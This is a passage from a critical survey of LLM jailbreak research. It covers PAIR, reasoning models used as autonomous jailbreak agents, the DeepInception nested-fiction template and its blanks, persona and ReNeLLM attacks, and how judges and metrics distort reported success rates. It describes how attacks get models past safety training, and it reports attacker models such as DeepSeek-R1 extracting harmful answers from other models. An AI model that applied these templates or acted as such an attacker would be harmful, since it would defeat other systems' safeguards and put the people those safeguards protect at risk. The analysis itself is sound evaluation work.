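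### Stronger attacker models

In the original experiments, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker model, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 result somewhat surprised Chao and colleagues, who list that model as by far the largest of the three. They suggest that its safety training made it less useful for attacking other models. They also had less control over the format of its output, because they could write the first few characters of a reply only with the open models. The comparison therefore doesn't separate a model's skill at writing attacks from the effects of its safety training.

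Panfilov and colleagues separated the two by removing the safety training from 22 open models through further fine-tuning. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using PAIR and three other attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score.

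More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve based on the gap between the two scores. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the typical curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

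If the attacking and target models both score 62% on the exam, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If the attacking model scores 85% instead, the rate rises to about 80%. If the 62% model attacks the 85% model, the rate falls to 5%.

Four early Llama models, including three versions of Llama-2, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the typical curve. They suspect the cause is unusually intensive safety training, which also made Llama-2 refuse some harmless requests. This fits PAIR's 4% success rate on Llama-2, and it means that a developer can make a model much more resistant than its general capability would predict. An attacker model's success correlated more closely with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. The researchers think persuasive skill may be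 the reason, but the correlation can't establish that.

The curve implies that a chat service's robustness test goes out of date, because the target model stays the same after release while better attacker models keep appearing. Anyone can download the open ones and remove their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing services whenever a much stronger open model comes out. They also want developers to measure how well a new model attacks other models before releasing it.

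For the same reason, PAIR's original settings are now a weak test of new models. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a study of newer jailbreak methods, PAIR with Mixtral and the usual 30 streams of three rounds scored 0% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Mixtral is a 2023 model and far less capable than the target, so the curve would predict very little success. The result is not evidence of how the target would fare against an attacker model of its own generation.

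Reasoning models are the newer kind of attacker. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four such models a single set of instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build trust and approach the request gradually. They used 70 harmful requests and counted only answers with the highest harm rating, reserved for detailed guidance a layperson could follow.

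DeepSeek-R1 obtained such an answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, largely because it often explained its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its own role with the target's. The targets differed just as much. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated answer to at least one attacker model for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%. The study's headline success rate of 97% means that 68 of the 70 requests worked in at least one of the 36 pairings, so it is a poor guide to how often any particular pair succeeded.

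Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of the targets' 900 replies got the highest rating, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is essential to high success rates. The average harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, support this less strongly. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.89 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.85, but Qwen3, which does reason, scored only 0.55. Reasoning seems to help a model attack only if the model can also avoid revealing its plan and stay in its role.

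The risk is that jailbreaking requires less and less skill. PAIR needed researchers to design the search and write examples of persuasion, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues only had to give their attacker models one set of instructions, with no further supervision. The attacker models' safety training did little to stop them. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised what was happening and withdrew, but usually after it had already obtained the harmful answer.

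Developers can use strong attacker models as well. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, mostly with malicious instructions hidden in material that AI agents read. In a test on unfamiliar scenarios, it found more working attacks than human testers had. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

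## DeepInception: a request placed inside nested fiction

In DeepInception, the attacker writes the request into a blank in a fixed template and sends the result as one message. The attack requires neither gradients nor a second model. Li and colleagues published the method in November 2023, a month after PAIR. The results below come from their 2024 revision, which includes tests on GPT-4o.

### The parts of the template

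The template asks the model for a story whose characters make up stories of their own, with characters who do the same. It has four blanks:

- the scene, meaning the kind of fiction, which is science fiction by default
- the number of characters
- the number of layers, or stories within stories
- the goal, which is the request the model would normally refuse

In the template, characters at each layer contribute something towards the goal, and the model sums up their ideas at the end. Li and colleagues also gave the characters a villain to defeat, to make the goal seem less objectionable.

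For the detective-novel assistant, the goal would be the culprit's name. The assistant might write about a book club on a space station where each member invents a detective and each detective offers a clue about the novel. The summary might then name the culprit, even though no single passage has to answer the reader's question.

### The comparison with Milgram's experiments

Li and colleagues based DeepInception on psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to act as teachers and give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but 65% of participants were willing to give shocks they had reason to believe were dangerous. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the teacher and the story is the learner. The nested instructions supposedly work like the experimenter's steady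 pressure and put the model in a state of "self-loss", in which it follows instructions without accounting for the danger.

The analogy to Milgram's experiments is loose. His participants thought they were hurting a real person, and an authority figure kept pressing them to continue. The DeepInception template is a single message from an ordinary user that presents everything as fiction. Li and colleagues' experiments vary the scene, the characters and the layers, but not the authority behind the request, so they don't test whether obedience contributes to the attack's success.

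### What the equation leaves open

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical version of their account. Let X be the request, X′ the template around it, H′ the harmless story text that the model writes first, and H the harmful text that follows. Then

p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H′ | X, X′) × p(H | H′, X, X′).

The first factor should be large, because most models will readily write a story. Li and colleagues argue that the second can also be large, however unlikely the model is to answer the plain request.

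The equation is not evidence for this, because it is just the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not an attack works. Suppose a model agrees to write the story 90% of the time. If harmful text follows in 40% of those stories, the attack succeeds 36% of the time, but if it follows in only 0.1% of them, the attack succeeds 0.09% of the time. To argue that the probability of harmful text following can be high, Li and colleagues cite the Milgram experiment, which studied people rather than language models.

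The DeepInception paper also takes harmful texts that GCG had obtained from Vicuna and measures their perplexity (how unlikely each text is) for Llama-2 in three contexts. The context was Llama-2's own answer to the nested-story template, to a persuasion attack called PAP, or to the plain request. Perplexity was lowest after the nested stories, so for this one model the stories made harmful text more likely.

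It is less clear that the nesting was responsible. The plain requests all received the lowest harmfulness rating, which the judge gives to refusals, and a harmful text is unlikely after a refusal. The nested stories had an average rating of 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of them probably already contained harmful material, which would make more text on the same subject easier to predict. A better control would have been an ordinary story of similar length about the same subject.

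### Whether fiction simply hides the request

In their appendix, Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation that doesn't require hypnosis or obedience: the fiction conceals the attacker's intent. A model learns to refuse requests that look harmful, and a request for a story looks harmless. They add that models' training data includes accounts of crimes, so a model may treat a criminal plan as a plot to continue.

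To test it, Li and colleagues removed parts of the template. The answers were least harmful when the prompt had no template or only a scene, more harmful when it had layers, and most harmful with the full template. The researchers interpret these versions as increasing degrees of concealment. If they are right, calling something a story does little by itself and most of the concealment comes from the layers. But the full template is also longer and more complicated, and its request for practical detail, which the reduced versions lack, could alone raise the harmfulness rating.

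The other ablations (tests that change or remove one part at a time) gave mixed results:

- **Layers:** Five layers worked better than one, but with too many the model sometimes forgot the original goal.
- **Characters:** Adding characters helped only sometimes.
- **Scenes:** The best scene depended on the model, though science fiction and satirical news did fairly well in general. Li and colleagues guess that the differences come from the models' pre-training data.

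Another possible explanation is that the layers give the model a demanding task. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, cite research suggesting that structured, multi-step tasks shift models from refusing towards finishing the task. That would explain why layers mattered more than the scene.

There is also some evidence that the disguise is incomplete. In *HauntAttack*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compare their own attack, which hides requests in reasoning puzzles, with older attacks including DeepInception. They plotted the internal activity of the model Qwen3-8B for different kinds of prompt. The older attacks lay closer to plain harmful requests than the puzzles did, yet DeepInception still succeeded on 61% of requests to this model. The model may therefore detect that a prompt resembles a harmful request and answer anyway. This evidence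 is weak because the plot pools the older attacks and doesn't show where DeepInception falls.

### Results on two sets of requests

Li and colleagues reported a harmfulness score rather than a success rate. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the score is the average rating as a percentage of 5, so a model that refuses everything scores 20%. The table shows their results on a subset of AdvBench without repeated requests. They ran GCG only on the open models.

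| Target model | DeepInception | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 69.6% | 26.0% | 64.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 49.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.8% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 23.6% | – |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 34.0% | – |

The 41.6% for GPT-4 is an average rating of about 2.1. The judge's instructions assign a 2 to guarded or general answers that contain nothing plainly objectionable. The average could come mostly from answers like these, or from many refusals and a minority of very harmful answers.

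The scores have other problems. PAIR scores 20.0% on GPT-4, the lowest score possible, although its developers reported success on 48% of their requests to that model. Falcon's score for DeepInception is 69.6% in one of Li and colleagues' tables and 37.6% in another, though both should cover the same requests. The large gap between DeepInception and PAIR on most models is therefore only rough evidence that the template works better.

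On the second set of requests, from JailbreakBench, the template alone had almost no effect. The next table also includes PAP and AutoInception, the variant with follow-up questions.

| Target model | DeepInception | PAP | AutoInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6% | 32.2% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.8% | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 30.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4 | 22.6% | 32.2% | 42.0% |
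| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 28.8% | 57.4% |

The template's score on GPT-3.5 fell from 55.6% on AdvBench to 22.2% on JailbreakBench. The new requests are the most obvious cause, but the results don't show what about them made the difference. PAP, which the template had beaten on every model in the AdvBench test, did better than the template on all five models on JailbreakBench. A high score on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence of how well the template works on other requests.

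### Follow-up questions after the story

Li and colleagues claim that a model stays "hypnotised" after the first answer, so an attacker can simply keep asking. They support this with a longer version of their equation, which leaves out the probability that the model writes the story. Restoring that factor gives the chain rule of probability again.

In one of two tests of the claim, Li and colleagues followed the story with new harmful requests in plain words. After five such requests, the score fell from 71.2% to 45.0% on Vicuna, from 42.8% to 28.6% on Llama-2, from 55.6% to 31.1% on GPT-3.5 and from 41.6% to 28.3% on GPT-4. It rose only on Falcon, from 69.6% to 73.4%. They nevertheless conclude that the follow-up requests produced more harmful content than the original attack.

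These numbers better support the weaker claim that the story had some lasting effect, though for most of the models it was much smaller than the template's own effect. Llama-2 had refused all the plain requests in the perplexity experiment, so a score of 28.6% instead of 20% suggests that some effect remained.

In the other experiment, the follow-up questions were about the story. Three of them raised the score from 24.0% to 53.0% on GPT-4 and from 64.0% to 77.0% on Vicuna, with smaller gains on Falcon and GPT-3.5. This is better evidence that a conversation can build on an initial success. But the gains don't require a lasting change in the model, because a question asking for more detail about a plot tends to get a more detailed answer.

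AutoInception automates these questions. For three rounds, GPT-4o mini reads the target's answer and writes the next question. The program always tells GPT-4o mini that its last attempt got the lowest possible score, so that it keeps trying. No judge actually scores the attempts.

AutoInception is closer to Milgram's persistent experimenter than the template is, but it also changes the threat model. It needs several messages, a second model and feedback from the target, much as PAIR does. Each question can also build on the story so far. Its scores of 30.9% to 69.9% come from such conversations and shouldn't count as results for the one-message template.

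### One message from anyone with a chat window

The template's threat model assumes that the attacker has only black-box access and a copy of the prompt. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the target or be able to write a persuasive prompt, and the same template can be used for every request. A service might look for repeated rewordings to detect PAIR, but that check would not flag DeepInception's single message.

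A real user can also ask for another answer when the first one fails. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this on Vicuna-7B with 50 AdvBench requests and a Qwen3 model as the judge. One answer per request gave a success rate of 32%, and five answers to the same prompt gave 66%. If every answer had the same 32% chance of success, at least one of the five would have succeeded for about 85% of requests. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were consistently harder than others.

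They also sent the requests without any jailbreak, which shows how much the template added:

| Target model | Plain request, one answer | DeepInception, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 50% |

On Vicuna, only four more of the 50 requests succeeded with the template than without it, which could easily be chance. The gains on the other two models were much larger. All these figures depend on the judge, and another classifier in the same study found no DeepInception successes on any of the three models.

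The template's main weakness is that everyone who uses it sends nearly the same text. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It identified DeepInception prompts with 100% accuracy on three 7-billion-parameter models, even from the first layer. The model has done little processing by then, so the detector was probably recognising the wording rather than the harmful intent. An attacker could reword the template, but that would take some of the effort a ready-made prompt is meant to save.

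### Other attacks that use fiction

DeepInception belongs to an older family of jailbreaks that includes persona prompts such as DAN. Those prompts have the model play a character, while DeepInception has it narrate a story about characters.

Fixed persona prompts work much less well on newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three of these prompts with five attempts per request. The prompts succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna, but on no more than 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests without a persona succeeded more often on those two models, at 7% and 5%. Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models against these personas, so that using one now makes a refusal more likely.

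ReNeLLM, another attack from 2023, is closer to DeepInception. A language model rewrites the request and the program places it in one of several scenarios, such as a text for the target to complete, so the prompt varies between attempts. In Luo and Han's tests, with up to 80 queries per request, ReNeLLM succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.

Xu and colleagues found that ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate of 13 attacks, at 66.6% across ten models. It reached 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 0% on Qwen2.5-Max. Its results also varied the most when they repeated the same requests, probably because its rewriting changes so much between attempts.

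High success rates for nested scenarios can include answers that are irrelevant to the original request. *The Plot Twist* (2025) tests ReNeLLM on BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images. The success rate was 86.5% when any unsafe answer counted, but only 20.0% when the answer also had to be relevant to the original request. The same could happen with DeepInception, since a story about a crime may contain a lot of alarming language but little that would help anyone commit it.

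For example, Li and colleagues showed OpenAI's o1 answering a request about cutting down a stop sign with a plan that involved a robotic arm with a nanotechnology-enhanced blade. They showed only one answer because they couldn't run a large test on that model.

Later attacks vary the story instead of relying on a fixed template. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes a small model, fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, that automatically turns requests into narratives. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 40 short tales by hand and asked models to analyse them. These single-message attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Rates ranged from about a third on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3 Max.

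These results show that fiction was still a serious weakness in the models of late 2025, but they aren't directly comparable with DeepInception's because Bisconti and colleagues' tales already contained some of the harmful material. An attack could therefore succeed partly because the model repeated or expanded on the prompt.

### The template on newer models

*HauntAttack* reports the broadest test of the original template on newer models. Ma and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on all 520 AdvBench behaviours, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They counted an answer as a success if its risk score was at least 6 out of 10.

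| Target model | DeepInception's success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.1% |
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 32.1% |
| o1-pro | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% |
| o3-mini | 1.0% |

The average success rate across all 11 models was 57.7%, the highest of the five older attacks in the comparison. Reasoning before answering didn't protect every model against a template from 2023. However, open models with little safety training raised the average considerably, and the attack succeeded less than a third of the time on every closed model. *Narrative Paradoxes in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a lower figure for DeepSeek-R1, 56.2%.

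Ma and colleagues also tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 before and after other researchers gave it additional safety training. DeepInception's success rate fell from 91.6% to 0%, even though Ma and colleagues report that the training data didn't include its template. One of their own puzzle attacks still worked 44% of the time on the retrained model. The template's high scores on some reasoning models may therefore be due more to missing safety training than to the nested fiction.

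There seem to be no published results for the template on the leading closed models of 2026. The large comparisons by Luo and Han and by Xu and colleagues both include ReNeLLM but omit DeepInception.

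## Why the reported success rates disagree

Four research groups tested GCG on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and published very different figures. Zou and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported a success rate of 56%. Chao and colleagues reported 2% in the PAIR paper, and Boreiko and colleagues reported 36% in their study of perplexity. The DeepInception paper by Li and colleagues reports a harmfulness score of 20.4%.

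### GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat

| Study | Result | Requests | Judge | System prompt | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 56% success | First 100 AdvBench behaviours | "Reasonable attempt", sometimes decided by a person | Default chat template | 500 steps of 512 evaluations |
| Chao and colleagues | 2% success | 100 JailbreakBench behaviours | Llama Guard | Llama-2's safety instructions | 500 steps of 512 evaluations |
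| Boreiko and colleagues | 36% success | 300 HarmBench behaviours | HarmBench's classifier | Llama-2's safety instructions | HarmBench's settings |
| Li and colleagues | 20.4% harmfulness | AdvBench without repeats | GPT-4 rating from 1 to 5 | Default | Settings from GCG's public code |

Both groups used the same search budget, so it can't explain the gap between 56% and 2%. The system prompt is a more likely cause. Llama-2's standard prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, which may make a successful suffix harder to find. But Boreiko and colleagues used the same prompt and still got 36%, so the prompt alone doesn't reduce GCG's success rate to 2%.

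The choice of requests may matter more. In an appendix, Chao and colleagues report a second test, on 50 AdvBench behaviours, where GCG succeeded against Llama-2 54% of the time, almost the original figure. DeepInception's score on GPT-3.5 also fell sharply when Li and colleagues moved from AdvBench to JailbreakBench. However, Chao and colleagues' two tests may differ in more than their requests. The appendix lists 5,120 queries per GCG success instead of 256,000 and doesn't specify the judge.

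The limit on answer length also differed. Chao and colleagues let the target model write up to 150 tokens, about a paragraph, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed 512. An answer that opens with a long preamble might not reach anything harmful within 150 tokens.

### How judges decide and how often they are wrong

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot assist". An answer that contains none of them counts as a jailbreak. (The caption above the list in the PAIR paper states this rule backwards.) This judge wrongly counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as jailbreaks. It also misses some harmful answers, because the list includes words such as "illegal" and "creativity". A full set of instructions that ends with a warning that the act is illegal would count as a refusal.

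Llama Guard is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe using a written list of categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm. Chao and colleagues also instruct it to label as safe any answer that agrees to help but contains nothing harmful.

A general model such as GPT-4 can also act as a judge if given a scoring guide. Chao and colleagues tried this with a scale from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. Li and colleagues averaged their own ratings instead.

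To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 100 answers to AdvBench requests, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each answer, with 95% agreement, and the majority label was the ground truth. The table shows four of the six judges they tested.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
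| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard even though it missed almost half the jailbreaks. They preferred undercounting successes to counting harmless answers as jailbreaks, and anyone can download Llama Guard and repeat the test.

With only about 50 answers in each group, the 23% and the 47% could each be off by more than ten percentage points. But Boreiko and colleagues later labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found similar error rates for Llama Guard, which missed 52% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 8% of the other answers. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B, missed 18% and wrongly flagged 4%.

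A judge's error rate depends on both the exact model version and the instructions it receives. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo received the same instructions, yet one missed 7% of jailbreaks and the other 51%. Boreiko and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B two sets of instructions. It missed 42% of jailbreaks with JailbreakBench's and 6% with their own, which list kinds of content to treat as harmful. Their instructions may have had an advantage, since members of the same team wrote them and labelled the answers.

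A judge's errors affect a success rate in a predictable way:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

The next table applies this formula to three hypothetical attacks, using Boreiko and colleagues' error rates for HarmBench's classifier and Chao and colleagues' for the others.

| True success rate | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | HarmBench's classifier |
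|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 9% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 54% | 30% | 55% | 43% |
| 90% | 78% | 48% | 85% | 74% |

Checking for refusal phrases makes a weak attack look five times as successful as it is, while Llama Guard almost halves the measured success rate of a strong one. These figures are a rough guide, because a judge's error rates depend on the answers being judged. For example, Llama Guard flagged 2% of GCG's results on Llama-2, below its 7% false-alarm rate on the labelled set, so plain refusals must trigger it less often than the harmless answers in that set did.

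If GCG's true success rate on Llama-2 were 56%, Llama Guard would report about 33% according to the formula, so the judge could account for less than half of the drop from 56% to 2%. No study has varied the requests, the system prompt and the answer length one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the rest of the drop.

### PAIR on Vicuna

PAIR's published success rates on Vicuna include 88%, 19% and 17%. The 17% figure comes from *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a 2026 paper that proposes a success measure penalizing repeated queries.

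| Study | Success | Vicuna model | Requests | Judge | System prompt | Attacker model and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 88% | 13B | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | Vicuna's own | Mixtral, up to 90 prompts |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 19% | 13B | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier | Llama-2's safety instructions | Mixtral, HarmBench's settings |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | 17% | 7B | 100 from JailbreakBench | Gemma 4 26B | Default settings | Gemma 4 12B, 20 iterations |

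The 19% and 17% look like two studies confirming each other, but they share neither the model, the requests, the judge nor the attacker model. (Boreiko and colleagues also have a 17% of their own, for a version of PAIR on Vicuna-13B whose prompts must pass their perplexity filter.)

The 88% and 19% success rates are easier to compare, because both come from Vicuna-13B with Mixtral as the attacker model. Vicuna's own system prompt asks only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Boreiko and colleagues replaced it with Llama-2's safety instructions, which probably explains part of the drop. They also used different requests.

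The judge could also have contributed in a way the formula doesn't capture. PAIR stops as soon as its judge accepts an answer, so a single false alarm in up to 90 attempts makes a failed search count as a success. If every failed answer had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of 90-attempt searches would produce at least one (1 − 0.93^90). That doesn't happen with firm refusals, since PAIR scored 0% on Claude-2. But Vicuna may produce many borderline answers, which create more chances for a false alarm. GCG's search follows the loss, so it doesn't stop at the first answer a judge wrongly accepts.

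An unreliable judge inside the search can also lower the final score. Li and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 gave unreliable scores when used to guide PAIR, and that the prompts drifted from the original request. If the inner judge accepts a useless answer, the search ends early and a better judge marks the result as a failure. This might help explain why PAIR got the lowest possible score on GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' tests, whereas Chao and colleagues had reported 48%.

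The Gemma judge in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* applied a stricter test than Llama Guard. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer was unsafe and matched a partial response supplied with the request. The judge's error rates are unknown because the paper didn't calibrate it against human labels.

These choices can change which attack scores higher. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR beat GCG by 88% to 56% in Chao and colleagues' main test, but in Boreiko and colleagues' test GCG beat PAIR by 70% to 19%. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, GCG led by 54% to 17% on Vicuna-7B, while PAIR led by 60% to 53% on Zephyr-7B.

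### What DeepInception's percentages mean

On Li and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, a model gets a 1 if it refuses or changes the subject, and a 5 if it fully carries out the request. Li and colleagues report the average rating as a percentage of 5, so a score of 20% means no harm at all.

GCG's 20.4% on Llama-2 is an average rating of 1.02 out of 5. All the scores in the main table are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be if each attack were tested on 50 requests. If there were 50, then 49 answers were rated 1 and one was rated 2. The 20.4% therefore means that GCG failed almost completely, much like Chao and colleagues' 2%, and not that it succeeded on a fifth of requests.

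The disagreement is also harder to explain by the choice of requests, because Li and colleagues took theirs from AdvBench, as Zou and colleagues did, and GCG still failed. The remaining differences include the judge, the exact subset of requests and possibly the system prompt.

The next table converts the main results for all three attacks. An average rating also sets an upper limit on the share of answers that were fully harmful (rated 5). That share is highest if all the other answers were rated 1, when it equals (average − 1) / 4.

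| Target model | DeepInception, average rating | DeepInception, highest possible share rated 5 | PAIR, average rating | GCG, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 3.48 | 62.0% | 1.30 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.56 | 64.0% | 2.46 | 4.30 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.14 | 28.5% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.78 | 44.5% | 1.18 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.08 | 27.0% | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 33.0% | 1.70 | – |

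DeepInception's 41.6% on GPT-4 thus means that at most 27% of the answers got the top rating, and possibly none did.

Some of the paper's tables contain entries of 0%, which a scale from 1 to 5 can't produce. Most of these entries come from a separate 0-to-5 scale in the appendix, where 0% means no harm. DeepInception scores 11.2% on GPT-4 on that scale.

The second scale probably also explains Falcon's two conflicting DeepInception scores, 69.6% and 37.6%. Falcon's score on the 0-to-5 scale is exactly 37.6%, so someone may have copied that number into a table that otherwise uses the 1-to-5 scale.

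However, the change of scale doesn't account for every difference. GCG scores 86.0% on Vicuna on the first scale and 8.4% on the second. Moving the floor from 20% to zero would only lower 86.0% to 82.5%, so the two tests must also have differed in their answers or in how strictly the judge rated them.

A few impossible scores remain in the main text. When Li and colleagues followed PAIR with plain harmful requests, they reported scores of 0.0% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one score of 19.6% on Llama-2. These could come from the 0-to-5 scale or from counting missing ratings as zero. They shouldn't be used as evidence that DeepInception's effect lasts longer than PAIR's, because the DeepInception scores beside them may have a different minimum.

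### Answers that comply but are useless

A model can stop refusing and still give no real help. For example, an assistant told not to reveal the culprit in a detective novel might name the wrong character, and a judge that looks for refusals would count that as a jailbreak. Someone who has read the novel would notice the mistake, but a tester can't easily check whether instructions for a crime would work.

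The judges treat flawed answers differently. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt as a success. HarmBench's classifier rejects vague or very short answers but accepts computer code with errors, as long as it is a clear attempt at the request. When Boreiko and colleagues labelled answers by hand, they required each jailbreak to be harmful and relevant to the request, but not correct.

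Graded scales don't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example of a response that scores 2 on their 0-to-5 scale. The prompt requests a message encouraging self-harm, and the response instead urges the reader to keep living, yet it would count as 40% when the scores are averaged.

Alexandra Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT (2024) to deal with "empty jailbreaks". It assesses whether an answer contains useful harmful information. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* also mentions Expected Harm, which weights the severity of an answer by how likely someone is to act on it.

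An attack can make a model's answers worse. Zou and colleagues joined three GCG suffixes into one long suffix and found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the message and asked for clarification. A jailbroken model that does answer may still be less accurate than a model that never learned to refuse, and a plain success rate would not measure this loss.

Judges can disagree sharply about the stories DeepInception produces. On the full AdvBench list, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's answers an average harm rating of 3.0 out of 5, but Llama Guard labelled 88.5% of them safe. GPT-4's own answers averaged 2.3, and Llama Guard labelled 96.9% of them safe. Even among the answers with the highest harm rating, Llama Guard labelled 90% of GPT-3.5's and all of GPT-4's as safe.

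Li and colleagues conclude that DeepInception gets harmful content past safety classifiers. GPT-4 may instead have overrated dramatic stories with little practical content. Llama Guard misses about half of jailbreaks in general, so its errors alone don't show which explanation is right. People with relevant expertise would have to read the answers and judge whether they would help anyone.

### Before comparing two rates

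In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2025), a position paper on success rates in AI safety testing, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons are meaningful only if the studies measure the same thing and their judges measure it accurately. GCG's 56% and DeepInception's 41.6% measure different things, because the first is a share of requests and the second is an average rating. PAIR's 88% and 19% are both shares of requests, but they also measure different things because the requests and system prompts differed.

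Before comparing two figures, a reader should find out:

- whether each is a success rate or an average rating, and what score a complete refusal would get
- which version and size of the target model the researchers used, with which system prompt
- which requests they tested, and how many
- how many attempts each request allowed, and whether one success was enough
- how long the answers could be
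- which judge they used, with which instructions, and how often it disagreed with people on similar answers
- whether the same judge also guided the attack

Results in the same table usually share most of these conditions, so they are safer to compare than results from separate papers. But a shared judge is fair only if it makes similar errors on both attacks. Llama Guard might flag a list of instructions obtained with GCG but miss the same instructions inside a DeepInception story. GCG would then appear stronger even if both attacks obtained the same information. To rule this out, researchers need to check the judge against human labels separately for each attack.

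## What each attack costs and whether it reaches closed models

A success rate doesn't measure how much time and computation an attack takes. An attack that works on half of all requests is a bigger threat if each attempt takes one message than if it takes hours on a specialised processor. GCG's search also can't run on a closed model, so the attacker has to search on an open model and hope that the suffix transfers to the closed one.

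### Preparation and each further request

The cost of attacking n requests has two parts:

total cost = preparation + n × cost per request

The three attacks divide their costs between these parts very differently.

| Attack | Preparation | Work for each further request | Messages to a closed service per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate suffixes | None | 256,000 evaluations on the attacker's own copy of a model | 1 |
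| GCG, universal suffix | Up to 6.4 million evaluations per model | Pasting the suffix | 1 |
| PAIR | Almost none, because the instructions are public | A new search | Up to 90 |
| DeepInception | Copying the template | Filling in the blank | 1 |

Chao and colleagues measured PAIR's cost on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target, and compared it with GCG's.

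| | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Memory | 366 MB of ordinary memory | 72 GB of GPU memory |
| Price | $0.026 | Not reported |

PAIR can run on an ordinary computer because other companies' servers can run both the attacker and target models, and its cost is what those companies charge. That cost was about three cents on Vicuna, but Vicuna is an easy target, and better-defended models cost more because PAIR needs more queries. GCG has to load the whole target model onto a graphics processor (GPU), here an Nvidia A100 built for data centres.

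GCG takes 1.8 hours to run 256,000 evaluations (500 steps of 512 candidates each). Chao and colleagues say that PAIR is more than 250 times as efficient in queries, but PAIR's average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna gives a ratio of 25,600. A GCG evaluation only computes the loss of one suffix, while each PAIR query requires the attacker model to write a prompt and the target to write an answer, so neither ratio measures the difference in compute.

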